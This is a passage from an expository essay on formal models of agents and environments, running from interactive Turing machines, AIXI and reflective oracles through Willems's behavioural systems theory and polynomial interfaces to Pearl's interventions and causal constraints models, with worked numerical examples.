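Much of this dispute conflates two claims. The first is that interactive behaviour is a different kind of object from a function that maps an input word to an output word. The example of the answering machine is enough to establish this. ERCIM News illustrates it with an autopilot, which cannot receive complete weather data for its route before take-off but can react to the weather during the flight.

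The second claim is that interaction lets a machine solve problems that no Turing machine can. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* makes this claim explicitly, and argues for it by noting that today's systems take input and produce output throughout a computation. That fact supports only the first claim. The arguments for the second all require an uncomputable partner, uncomputable advice or an infinite design that no program could produce.

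*Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) states the difference concisely when it says that persistent Turing machines extend computing to "computable nonfunctions over histories rather than noncomputable functions over strings". The paper is an unreliable source on other matters, since its full title includes a claim to have separated P from NP. The word "nonfunctions" is also a little misleading, because a deterministic machine's reply is a function of the whole history, though not of the latest input alone. An ordinary Turing machine can compute the same function if it is given the complete history each time, although it has to repeat the old work.

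A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. A deterministic persistent Turing machine that produces an output for every input is therefore a computable policy and can serve as an agent.

### Agent and environment on shared tapes

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes both the agent and the environment Turing machines. In each cycle, the agent p writes an action on one shared tape, the environment q reads it and writes an observation on a second shared tape, and p reads the observation. Each machine also has a private work tape. On each shared tape the reading head stays behind the writing head, so neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Hutter calls such machines chronological.

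The order of events is the same as in the room with the heater, where the heater acted before it observed. Each pair (p, q) produces exactly one sequence of actions and observations, so the two open machines together form a closed system.

So far the agent and the environment are interchangeable. Hutter breaks the symmetry by making part of each observation a reward, because he expects that people will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. Let V(p, q) be the total reward that p receives from q over a fixed number of cycles. If q is known and there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the policy p that maximizes V(p, q) can be found by trying every policy, and Hutter calls this case trivial.

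If the agent knows only a probability μ(q) for each environment, the best policy is the one that maximises the expected reward

Σ μ(q) V(p, q),

where the sum runs over all environments q. Hutter's agent AIXI is for the case in which even μ is unknown. It replaces μ(q) with the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length in bits of a program for q. A program of 10 bits therefore gets four times the weight of a program of 12 bits. As the interaction proceeds, AIXI drops every program that would have produced different observations in response to its actions, and chooses the next action by the weighted sum over the rest.

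For example, suppose two programs remain and there is one cycle to go. The 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1. The 12-bit program gives nothing for action 0 and a reward of 3 for action 1. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so action 0 scores 4 × 1 = 4 and action 1 scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI chooses action 0. If the 12-bit program gave a reward of 5 instead of 3, AIXI would choose action 1, even though it assigns that program a lower probability.

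### Why AIXI is not one of its own environments

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not. Some programs that agree with the history so far will never write another observation, and no algorithm can always tell which ones. So no Turing machine can compute AIXI's sum exactly, which means that AIXI is not a chronological Turing machine.

This matters when the environment contains another agent. If two AIXI agents play a game, each faces an uncomputable environment, which isn't on its list of programs and so gets no weight. Each may still predict the other well for a while, but the general guarantees for AIXI don't apply, because they assume a computable environment.

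Every computable agent fails in some computable environment where another computable agent would succeed. For any computable policy p with two possible actions, one can write an environment that runs p on the history to find which action p would choose, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. This environment is computable because p is. In it, p never receives any reward, while a policy that always does the opposite of p, which is also computable, receives 1 in every cycle.

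Hutter also defines a computable variant, AIXItl, and claims that it is more intelligent than any other agent limited to time t and program length l. But AIXItl's own computation time is of order t · 2^l, so it is not itself limited to time t.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a class of machines that can contain both the agents and their environments. The machines in this class can toss coins and consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A question consists of a machine M and a number t between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than t. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

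- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than t, the answer is always yes.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − t, the answer is always no.
- In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The last rule covers machines that output 1 with probability exactly t, and many machines that might never halt. It also prevents the usual paradox, in which a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y were below 1/2, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no. Only y = 1/2 is consistent, and the rules allow it.

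This is the contradictory loop a = 1 − a from the discussion of coupled Mealy machines, but it has the solution a = 1/2 if a can be a probability. Fallenstein et al. use a fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one oracle satisfies the rules for all machines at once.

An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected reward is 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 0. The agent describes a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the machine simulates action 1, then outputs 1 with probability equal to the reward and 0 otherwise. On tails, it simulates action 0, then outputs 0 with probability equal to the reward and 1 otherwise. The machine therefore outputs 1 with probability (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. This probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected reward, so the agent asks the oracle about this machine with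 t = 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

The agent is now a machine of the same kind as the ones it asks about. An environment that contains such an agent is also in the class, so agents can model one another. In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. A asks whether B shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A, and shows tails if the answer is yes. If B favoured heads, A would always show heads, so B would always show tails, which is a contradiction. The same happens if B favours tails or if A favours either side, so each player must show heads exactly half the time.

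That is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and co-authors prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and one another's programs. Neither player in matching pennies tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends this to agents that have to learn what their environment is. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other agents actually do. AIXI's beliefs lack a grain of truth when it faces another AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the class of policies includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. The oracle gives an answer even about a machine that never halts,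 which removes the obstacle that made AIXI uncomputable. An agent can narrow down a probability for the next observation by querying the oracle with different thresholds t.

Even with a grain of truth, an agent that maximises expected reward may not learn to act well, because it may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief. Leike and his co-authors get a better guarantee from Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. When several such agents share a computable environment, their behaviour converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

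No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, although Leike and his co-authors show that a program can approximate one ever more closely. The rules also allow many different oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Under one reflective oracle both choose left, and under another both choose right. The theorem about Nash equilibria assumes that both drivers consult the same oracle. If they consulted different ones, one could keep left and the other right, because each oracle would correctly predict a driver who consulted that same oracle, but the oncoming driver would be consulting the other one.

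## Systems with no fixed input and output

In every open model so far, the modeller decided which values were inputs and which were outputs before connecting the system to anything. Willems argues in *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* that this is the wrong way to start modelling a physical system, because physical laws restrict which values can occur together without specifying that some variables cause others. The gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature without making any of them the input.

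Willems therefore defines a system by its behaviour, the set of trajectories that its laws allow. A trajectory gives the values of all the system's variables over time. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, describe such a model as an exclusion law, which starts with every conceivable outcome and rules some out.

Connecting two systems means making them share variables. If they share all their variables and have behaviours B and B′, their joint behaviour is the intersection B ∩ B′, the set of trajectories that both systems' laws allow. If they share only some, each behaviour is first extended to include the other system's unshared variables, which it leaves unrestricted, and the joint behaviour is the intersection of the extended behaviours.

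### A resistor and its source

The voltage V across a 2-ohm resistor and the current I through it satisfy V = 2I at every moment. If someone sets the voltage, the current is V/2. If someone sets the current, the voltage is 2I. Both descriptions give the same behaviour, and nothing about the resistor favours either. What it is connected to makes the difference:

| Source | Law of the source | Joint outcome |
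|---|---|---|
| Ideal voltage source | V = 10, any current | V = 10, I = 5 |
| Ideal current source | I = 3, any voltage | V = 6, I = 3 |
| Battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm | V = 12 − I | V = 8, I = 4 |

The voltage is the resistor's input in the first row and its output in the second. In the third row, neither component determines a value alone, but their two equations together determine both values.

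One can still treat the battery and resistor as two machines in a loop. Suppose the resistor takes a voltage and outputs a current, and the battery takes a current and outputs a voltage. Starting with a current of 0 and going round the loop repeatedly gives currents of 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on, which converge to 4. If each machine's input and output are swapped, the currents are 12, −12, 36, −60 and so on, which do not converge. Both calculations describe the same circuit, so the direction is a choice about how to calculate.

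Some connections have no solution, and others have many. An ideal 10-volt source and an ideal 12-volt source can't share a voltage, so their joint behaviour is empty. Two ideal 10-volt sources can share a voltage, but any current can then flow between them. The first case corresponds to a loop of Mealy machines with no fixed point, and the second to a loop with several.

### Connecting two systems of the same kind

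The objection is most persuasive when the two systems are alike. In a lecture, *The Behavioral Approach to Systems and Control* (2002), Willems considers a water tank whose natural inputs are the pressures at its openings and whose natural outputs are the flows. Joining two such tanks makes the pressures at the joint equal, and the flow out of one becomes the flow into the other. The connection equates input with input and output with output, whereas coupling requires each output to become an input.

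Welding has the same effect. Take two blocks of 2 kg and 3 kg, each of which moves in response to the force on it, so that force is the input and position the output. Someone welds them together and pushes the first with a force of 10 newtons. The weld makes their positions equal, and it exerts opposite forces on the two blocks. If the weld pushes the second block with force F, and both accelerate at a, then

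10 − F = 2a and F = 3a,

so a is 2 metres per second squared and F is 6 newtons. Neither block has sent the other a position or a force. Engineers who want a diagram with arrows can replace the pair with a single 5 kg block, or put a very stiff spring between them that takes two positions and outputs two forces. The first option removes the weld from the model and the second only approximates it.

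The behavioural method models components separately and combines them only at the end. In *Interconnected Systems* (2008), Willems models a circuit of two resistors, a capacitor, an inductor and two connectors by writing down the law of each component and connection. He then eliminates the resulting 28 voltages and currents, which leaves one differential equation for the voltage and current at the outside terminals. Elimination always yields differential equations for linear systems with constant coefficients, but the terminal behaviour of a nonlinear system may not be the solution set of any system of differential equations.

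The same lecture calls it a "historical misconception" to treat the input/output approach as the primary and universal view of open systems. But Willems concedes that connecting an output to an input is often natural. For example, water falling from a tap into a bucket affects the level in the bucket, but the level doesn't affect the tap.

### Finding the inputs in the equations

A modeller can still identify inputs in a behavioural model after writing down its laws. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, calls a group of variables free if the laws allow every possible trajectory for them. A free group is maximally free if, once its trajectories are fixed, the other variables can vary only through their starting conditions. A maximally free group can serve as the inputs, with the remaining variables as the outputs.

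For linear systems, the number of inputs is the number of variables minus the number of independent equations. The resistor has two variables and one equation, so it has one input. The count doesn't determine which variable is the input. Zerz (2008), in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, notes that a system's law can generally be interpreted in terms of cause and effect in several valid ways.

The cart on a track, with position p, velocity v and push u, obeys

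p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u.

The cart model has three variables and two equations, so again there is one input. The push is free, because the cart can receive any sequence of pushes. The position is also free, because any sequence of positions determines the velocities and pushes. For example, if the positions are 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, the velocities are the differences between successive positions, 0, 5, 0, 0, and the pushes are the differences between successive velocities, 5, −5, 0.

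Timing is a reason to choose the push as the input. Computing a push from the positions requires the positions one and two steps later, so a machine that received the positions one by one would have to output each push before receiving the positions it needs. With the push as input, each position depends only on earlier pushes and the starting state. In continuous time, the corresponding test rules out any choice of inputs that makes an output depend on an input's derivatives. Willems shows that every linear system of the kind he studies has at least one choice that passes. The resistor has two, because its voltage and current determine each other at the same instant, so the test doesn't determine which of them is the input.

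The room's law allows every sequence of heater settings, but not every sequence of temperatures, since the room can't go from 19 to 22 degrees in one step. The heater's law allows every sequence of temperatures, but after the first step the heater must be on exactly when the temperature is below 20. The setting is therefore free only in the room, and the temperature is free only in the heater. When the two are combined, only 22 trajectories are possible, one for each starting state, and neither variable is free.

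### Control as interconnection

If connecting systems means intersecting their behaviours, a controller is a system that restricts what another system can do. Willems's main example is the spring and damper that close a door. Let θ be the angle of the door, M its mass, F the force from the closing mechanism and E the force from a person pushing. The mechanism has mass m, damping d and spring constant k. In simplified units, the laws are

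Mθ″ = F + E for the door, and mθ″ + dθ′ + kθ = −F for the mechanism.

Together they give (M + m)θ″ + dθ′ + kθ = E. The designer chooses a spring strong enough to close the door but weak enough for people to open it, and enough damping to keep it from slamming.

A door closer controls a door without a sensor or a computer. If we treat it as a feedback loop, it measures the door's angle and outputs a force that depends on the angle's second derivative. Control students are warned against differentiating measurements because it amplifies noise, but Willems points out that no such amplification occurs in a real door closer.

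The starting states are also restricted, which is unusual for a feedback loop. The door and the mechanism each have an angle and a velocity, but once joined they share a single angle and a single velocity, so the person who attaches the mechanism has to make their angles and velocities match. A Moore agent and a Mealy environment, by contrast, can start in any pair of states.

Willems proves that when control is treated as restriction, some interconnection makes any linear system with at least one free variable stable, meaning that all its remaining trajectories die out. He expects objections, and a cart that someone can lift to a new position but can never stop shows why. The law "v = 0" is an allowable controller, and its intersection with the cart's behaviour contains no rolling carts. The controller rules out the runs in which the cart was rolling to begin with, rather than stopping a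 rolling cart.

Willems excludes this case by requiring a regular interconnection, in which the controller's equations are independent of those of the system it controls. The interconnection here isn't regular, because the cart's equation v′ = v already follows from v always being 0. With regular interconnections, a controller can stabilise a system only if every trajectory's past has some continuation that dies out. A rolling cart whose velocity can't be changed has no such continuation, so it can't be stabilised this way.

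Every regular interconnection can be written as a feedback loop, although the loop may have to differentiate a signal. The loop can be written without differentiation if the joint system also needs as many starting values as the two separate systems need in total. The door closer doesn't meet this condition, because the joint system needs two starting values and the separate systems need four. Ordinary feedback is therefore a special case of interconnection.

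What a controller can achieve also depends on which variables it shares with the system. The 2002 lecture gives the exact condition for a joint behaviour to be achievable when the system and controller are linear. The joint behaviour must include everything the system can do while the shared variables are zero, because a linear controller always allows them to stay at zero, and it can include only what the system allows. In the earlier example of a cart whose velocity responds to pushes, if the controller shares only the push, the joint behaviour must include coasting at any speed. If it also shares the velocity, the law u = −v brings the cart to rest after one step, whatever its initial speed.

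### Whether an agent can do without a direction

Two systems that share a variable can influence each other through it. In the lecture, Willems asks whether the input at a car's steering wheel is the torque or the angle. The driver and the car share both, and the driver uses the wheel to steer and to feel the road. Actions and observations each go in only one direction, so a modeller who uses these terms needs to know which variable the agent sets.

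The room and heater example shows that we can tell actions from observations by checking which variables each law leaves free. An action is free in the environment's law and determined by the agent's law, while an observation is free in the agent's law and determined by the environment's. This works only while the two laws are separate. The list of 22 joint trajectories, like the closed update map, doesn't separate the room's law from the heater's, so someone who wants to try a different heater must already know which law to discard.

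The test can also give the wrong answer, as it does for an amplifier whose output voltage is 100 times its input voltage. As a set of pairs, the amplifier's behaviour is a straight line on which either variable is free, like the resistor's. The resistor's current adjusts when someone connects a 5-volt source to it. If someone connects that source to the amplifier's output instead, the intersection of the two laws gives an input of 0.05 volts, but the actual input stays at whatever the preceding circuit supplies. Willems uses the operational amplifier as an example of this, and accepts that logic devices often require inputs and outputs.

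So two devices can have behaviours of the same form even though influence runs both ways in one and only one way in the other. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene by setting one variable from outside and checking whether the other changes. The difference matters for agents because sensors and computers usually work like the amplifier. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, but turning the needle by hand doesn't warm the room.

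Willems could reply that a one-way device is only an approximation because every connection is ultimately physical. That may be true, but modellers need the approximation to treat something as an agent's choice. In the steering wheel example, the modeller can place the boundary at the signals from the driver's nerves to the muscles, which the car doesn't push back on in any important way. The signals are then the actions, and the arm, wheel and car form an environment in which torque and angle can remain shared variables without a direction.

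### Interfaces that change

Even when the direction is fixed, the inputs a system can receive may depend on its configuration. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), Smithe's thesis, illustrates this with an eye, which receives images only when it is open. Smithe's earlier draft, *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces* (2021), uses a hedgehog that rolls into a ball, which stops some signals from reaching its belly.

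*Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) develops a notation for such systems. Each state yields an output, the output determines which inputs are allowed, and each allowed input takes the machine to a next state. A Moore machine is the special case in which every output has the same set of inputs.

Suppose an eye can be open or closed, and that an open eye sees either "bright" or "dark". A closed eye has one possible input, which carries no information and only lets time pass. A simple animal might then have two states:

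| State | Output | Allowed input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Open | Dark | Watching |
| Watching | Open | Bright | Blinking |
| Blinking | Closed | Time passes | Watching |

The interface is the polynomial y² + y. Each term stands for an output, and its exponent is the number of inputs allowed with that output. Replacing y with the set of states S gives S² + S, where the plus sign means "or". An element of S² is a pair of next states, one for "bright" and one for "dark", and an element of S is a single next state. If there are two states, S² + S has 4 + 2 = 6 elements, and the machine assigns one of them to each state. In general, a machine with interface p is a function S → p(S). A polynomial functor is a rule such as p that turns one set into another in this way.

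The room can have several interfaces, depending on what the modeller leaves open:

| Model of the room | Interface |
|---|---|
| Shows its temperature and accepts "on" or "off" at every temperature | 11y² |
| The same, but accepts only "off" at 25 degrees and only "on" at 15 | 9y² + 2y |
| Includes the heater and shows the temperature | 11y |
| Includes the heater and shows nothing | y |

The last row is the closed model. It has only one possible output, so observing it reveals nothing, and only one possible input, so nobody can affect what happens next. Replacing y with S gives p(S) = S, so the function S → p(S) becomes S → S, the ordinary update map. A closed system is therefore an open system with a trivial interface. Smithe proves that this correspondence also holds in continuous time.

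A closed system has exactly one possible input at each step. If it had none, it would have no next state. Niu and Spivak use an output that allows no inputs to model an automaton that stops reading when it accepts a word. If the automaton's alphabet has two symbols, its interface is y² + 1. The y² term represents the non-accepting output, which allows two inputs, and the 1 is y⁰, which represents the accepting output, which allows none.

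A rule that supplies an input for every output still closes a system, but now each input must be one that the output allows. The animal has two such rules, since its surroundings can be bright or dark when its eye is open. The automaton that stops has none, because no input is available once it accepts.

When two systems interact, the rule connecting them takes both outputs and gives each system an allowed input, so restricting an interface doesn't always save work. If the room accepts only "off" at 25 degrees and the heater is on, the rule has to turn "on" into "off". The modeller no longer has to specify what the room does with "on" at 25 degrees, but has to specify this conversion instead.

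The connection can also change as the systems change. In an example from Niu and Spivak, a person's hand and a piece of chalk can each be up or down, and the person's fingers can be pressed together or not. When the person isn't holding the chalk, they can affect only whether it is under pressure, and only if their hand is at the same height. Once they hold it, the chalk also receives the height of the hand as an input. The chalk's interface is 2y² + 2y⁴. The first term covers its two heights when nobody is holding it, with two possible inputs at each, and the second covers its two heights when somebody is, with four possible inputs at each. Picking something up gives an agent new ways to act on it without changing the laws of the model.

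Polynomial interfaces let the set of inputs vary, but they don't answer Willems's objection, because the modeller still has to say which values are inputs. A resistor modelled with such an interface would have to take either the voltage or the current as its input.

### Whether a system can refuse an input

Niu and Spivak make the allowed inputs depend on the output, not directly on the state, because someone outside the system has to know which inputs are available. An outsider could detect a change in the available inputs, so the change ought to appear in the output.

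This restricts how one can model an agent's options. Suppose an agent can't see whether a door is locked. "Open the door" can't be an input available only when the door is unlocked, because the locked and unlocked states look the same. The input has to be "try the handle", and the next state depends on the lock. In chess, the available inputs can be just the legal moves, because the players can see the board.

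The computer scientists Nancy Lynch and Mark Tuttle made the opposite choice in their input/output automata, a model of distributed computer systems from the 1980s. Each automaton has input, output and internal actions. It controls when its output and internal actions occur, but has to accept every input in every state. A receiver therefore can't block a sender, whereas it can with reactive Turing machines.

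A file-reading program shows what each choice requires. In Niu and Spivak's version, the program accepts a request for a range of characters when it is ready, and only the command "advance" when it is busy. If the file contains HELLO and someone asks for characters 2 to 4, the program shows E, then L, then L, and stays busy until it has shown the second L. No request can interrupt it, so it is easy to prove that it shows the whole range if the commands keep coming. Under Lynch and Tuttle's rule, the program also needs an instruction for requests that arrive while it is busy. It could ignore the new request, queue it or abandon the current range, and whether it shows the whole range depends on which it does.

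An automaton that must accept every input can still ignore some by staying in the same state. A closed eye, for instance, could accept "bright" and "dark" and treat both as "time passes". This gives the same sequence of states as the interface y² + y, but it also lets the modeller later add a rule that a bright flash wakes a sleeping animal, since eyelids let some light through. With y² + y, the modeller would have to change the interface first, because the closed eye can't receive the flash as an input.

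A varying interface lets looking be modelled as an action, because opening the eye changes which observations can arrive. A model that must accept every input suits an agent that can't control what its surroundings do to it. Testing whether rolling into a ball protects the hedgehog requires a model that accepts every input, because the answer is already built into a model with a varying interface.

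## Changing one part of a model that stays closed

A modeller can also ask what would happen if one rule of a closed model were different, without adding any inputs. The changed model is still closed. This only requires the model to consist of separate rules, so that the modeller can replace one and keep the rest.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on this idea. His lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* describes an intervention as surgery on equations. Suppose a circuit doubles its input X to produce Y, then adds 1 to produce Z:

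Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1.

If X is 3, then Y is 6 and Z is 7. To find out what happens if someone forces Y to be 0, we replace the first equation with Y = 0 and solve again. Z is now 1, while X is still 3, because no remaining equation connects it to Y. The symbol for this operation is do(Y = 0). Equations like these, which each give one variable in terms of others, are called structural equations, and a set of them is a structural causal model. In such a model, Y is a cause of Z if, when we replace Y's equation with a chosen value, the solution for Z depends on that value.

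The result depends on how the modeller writes the equations. The pair X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 has the same solutions as the first pair, but it describes a circuit whose input is Z. In this circuit, do(Y = 0) deletes the second equation, which makes X equal to 0 and does not change Z. The pair 2X − 2Y + Z = 1 and 2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3 also has the same solutions, but neither equation is the equation for Y, so the modeller cannot tell which one to delete. Pearl credits the economist Herman Wold with proposing in 1960 that interventions "wipe out" equations. He suspects that economists dropped the idea because they disliked an operation whose result depends on more than the algebra.

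### Seeing and doing

Conditioning on an event means considering only the cases in which it happened, with all the rules unchanged. Pearl's example is wet grass. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 20% of nights regardless of the rain, and the grass is wet in the morning if either happened. The grass is then wet with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone sees wet grass, the probability that it rained is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. If someone wets the grass with a hose, they have replaced the rule for the grass, so the probability that it rained is still 0.3. In symbols, P(rain | wet) = 0.68 and P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.3.

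The two also differ when used to estimate an effect. Suppose a window is open half the time, and a heater is off for 90% of the hours when the window is open and 10% of the hours when it is closed. In one hour the heater adds 2 degrees if it is on, and the window removes 4 if it is open. The temperature then falls by an average of 3.6 degrees in the hours with the heater off and rises by an average of 1.6 in the hours with it on. From these records, the heater appears to add 5.2 degrees. An intervention on the heater cuts its link to the window, so the window is open half the time whether the heater is on or off. The average change is then −2 degrees with the heater off and 0 with it on, and the difference is the 2 degrees that the heater adds.

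Pearl describes a randomised drug trial as the same surgery carried out on people. Patients who choose their own treatment do so partly because of their income or diet, which may also affect their recovery. The trial replaces that choice with a coin toss, which doesn't depend on income or diet.

### The heater stuck off

The closed room has one rule for the temperature and one for the heater, which comes on when the new temperature is below 20. The intervention do(heater = off) replaces the second rule with "off" and also sets the heater to off at the start. Beginning at 19 degrees, the states are

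(off, 19), (off, 18), (off, 17), (off, 16), …

These are the temperatures that no starting state of the original model produces.

An intervention can also last for one step. The modeller gives each step its own equation for the heater and replaces only one, for example to turn the heater off at step 50. If the room is then at 19 degrees, it cools to 18, the normal rule turns the heater back on, and the room returns to 19. Replacing different combinations of these equations produces all eight sequences that are possible when the heater is set freely for three steps. In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) define a causal model in general as a family of models, one for each intervention. For interventions on the heater, this family contains the same information as an open model of the room with the heater setting as its input. The family also contains the heater's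 normal rule, so it predicts what happens when nobody interferes, and it lets the modeller replace the temperature's rule as well.

The update map alone does not determine the result of an intervention. One could rewrite the heater's rule in terms of the old state, so that the next setting is "on" if the old temperature was 18 or less, or if it was 19 or 20 and the heater was off. Each of the 22 states keeps its successor. Suppose the state is (off, 20), so the room is about to cool to 19, but someone makes the new temperature 25. Under the original rule, the heater responds to the 25 degrees and stays off. Under the rewritten rule, it comes on because the old state was (off, 20). To choose between the two rules, the modeller has to know what the heater's sensor measures and when.

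### Dependence and influence in coupled systems

Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, defines intervention directly for systems that evolve in steps. Two such systems are coupled when they have variables in common. The next value of a common variable combines the values that the two rules give it, for example by adding two forces. Within any such system, Weinstein distinguishes two relations between groups of variables A and B, relative to a set of states C:

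- A determines B if any two states in C that agree on A lead to next states that agree on B.
- A causally influences B if, for every state in C, changing the values of A alone can change the next values of B.

In the room, let C contain the 11 states that can occur after the first step. Among these states, the temperature alone determines the next temperature. But the heater still causally influences the next temperature, because switching it off at 19 degrees changes the next temperature from 20 to 18. The state (off, 19) isn't in C, but the definition of influence only requires the state before the change to be in C.

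Influence depends heavily on C because a change must be possible in every state in C. Switching the heater changes its next setting at 19 and 20 degrees, where one degree up or down decides whether it comes on, but not at 17. So the heater influences its own next setting if C contains only the states at 19 and 20 degrees, but not if C contains all 11.

Weinstein's intervention changes a value once and leaves the rules unchanged. Cooling the room from 19 degrees to 16 therefore requires switching the heater off again at every step. Pearl's surgery instead removes the rule that keeps turning the heater on.

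Weinstein points out that agents and environments influence each other in loops, while most of the theory of causality assumes graphs without loops. The paper is unfinished, and the proof of its criterion for when a system splits into two coupled parts reads "TBA". The criterion is also wrong as stated. Roughly, it requires that one part's private variables not affect whether a change to the other part's private variables makes a difference. Two bits that swap values at every step meet this criterion, because changing either bit always makes a difference. But they don't split into two parts with nothing in common, because each bit's next value depends on the other bit.

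### Interventions on differential equations

In continuous time, a rule gives a variable's rate of change. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, derive an intervention from feedback. To force a variable X towards a value ξ, they add the term κ(ξ − X) to its rate of change, which acts like a controller that measures X and corrects any deviation from ξ. They then let the strength κ go to infinity. In the limit, X starts at ξ and its rate of change is 0, while the equations for the other variables stay the same.

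A room loses heat to the outside, where it is 5 degrees, according to dT/dt = −(T − 5). Adding a controller that pushes the temperature towards 20 degrees with strength κ changes this to dT/dt = −(T − 5) + κ(20 − T). The room settles where the rate is zero, which is at 12.5 degrees for κ = 1, 18.5 for κ = 9 and 19.85 for κ = 99. The intervention do(T = 20) is the limit as κ grows, where the outside temperature no longer affects the room. In this sense, an intervention on a closed model is shorthand for coupling the model to something else.

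Scientists can often measure only where a system settles. Mooij and colleagues set every rate of change to zero and treat the resulting equations as structural equations. Three equal masses joined by springs between two walls, at positions 0 and 4, come to rest at 1, 2 and 3, each midway between its neighbours. If someone holds the middle mass at 3, the first moves to 1.5 and the third to 3.5. Replacing the middle mass's equation with one that sets its position to 3, and keeping the other two, gives the same result. The modeller has to label each equation with its variable, because once all the rates of change are zero, nothing else shows which equation belongs to which variable.

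The method assumes that the system settles in the same place from every starting state, with and without the interventions. Friction ensures this for the masses. Rabbits and wolves are different. In a standard model, with made-up numbers,

dR/dt = R(1 − W/10) and dW/dt = −W(1 − R/100),

where R is the number of rabbits and W the number of wolves. Suppose wardens shoot or release wolves so as to keep exactly 8. Replacing the wolves' equation leaves 0 = R(1 − 0.8), whose only solution is R = 0, so the equilibrium equations predict that the rabbits die out. In the differential equation they grow by 20% a year for ever. Mooij and colleagues make this mistake themselves, giving extinction as the outcome for every number of wolves except the critical one, which is 10 here. As Blom and colleagues say in their later paper, the rabbits die out only if there are too many wolves, and with too few there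 is no equilibrium at all.

### When the equilibrium depends on the start

Blom and colleagues' main example is a common chemical reaction. A substrate S flows in at a constant rate and binds to an enzyme E to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and the enzyme, and the product drains away. If every rate constant is 1, the concentrations change as follows:

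- dS/dt = 1 − SE + C
- dE/dt = −SE + 2C
- dC/dt = SE − 2C
- dP/dt = C − P

Setting these to zero gives C = 1, P = 1 and SE = 2, which doesn't determine S and E individually. The second and third equations differ only in sign, so there are only three independent equations for four unknowns. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, is E + C. It never changes, so its starting value provides the fourth equation. If E + C starts at 3, then E settles at 2 and S at 1. If it starts at 2, then E settles at 1 and S at 2.

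If S is held at 2, the remaining equilibrium equations require only that E, C and P be equal. In the reaction itself, each settles at 1.5 if the total is 3 and at 1 if the total is 2.

Adding the conservation law E + C = 3 to the list does not repair the model, because the law can fail when someone intervenes. If someone holds E at 1 by adding or removing enzyme, C is still 1, so E + C is 2. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable and deletes an equation only when someone sets its variable. The conservation law would have to be deleted when someone sets either E or C, and both already have their own equations. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of these four variables gives the right equilibrium in every case.

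They replace structural equations with causal constraints, each of which is an equation with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. In one example, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. In the reaction, E + C keeps its starting value unless someone sets E or C. A further constraint, that S − E keeps its starting value, applies only when someone holds C at 1. If someone holds C at any other value, S − E never stops changing, so the system has no equilibrium.

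Some constraints hold under every intervention. For a gas in a fixed volume, a structural causal model needs one equation that gives pressure from temperature and another that gives temperature from pressure. Setting both variables removes both equations, so the model allows any combination of values, including ones that violate the gas law. A causal constraints model keeps the law, so combinations that violate it have no solution. Such a model suits physical laws as Willems understood them.

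Causal constraints are more general than structural models, but they don't yet have the graphs that make structural models easy to read. In the enzyme example, a structural causal model of S, E and P alone is enough if nobody ever intervenes on the complex C. Which kind of model works therefore depends on which variables the modeller wants to be able to set.

### Nobody outside the universe

Pearl raises the main objection to his own method. Bertrand Russell had argued that causes have no place in physics, because physical equations are symmetrical and causes are not. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" refer to different surgeries, one removing the equation for A and the other removing the equation for B. He supposes Russell would reply that there is only one world, and that all the equations of physics together describe it. Pearl grants this and says that in a model of the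 entire universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene.

He replies that scientists rarely study the entire universe. They pick out a piece and treat the rest as background. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes in which light travels from an object to a person's eye, and the person's hand points at the object. The direction of causation depends on where the scientist draws the boundary. If the piece under study is the object and the light, moving the hand changes the angle of a ray, whereas if it is the brain, a change in the ray makes the hand move.

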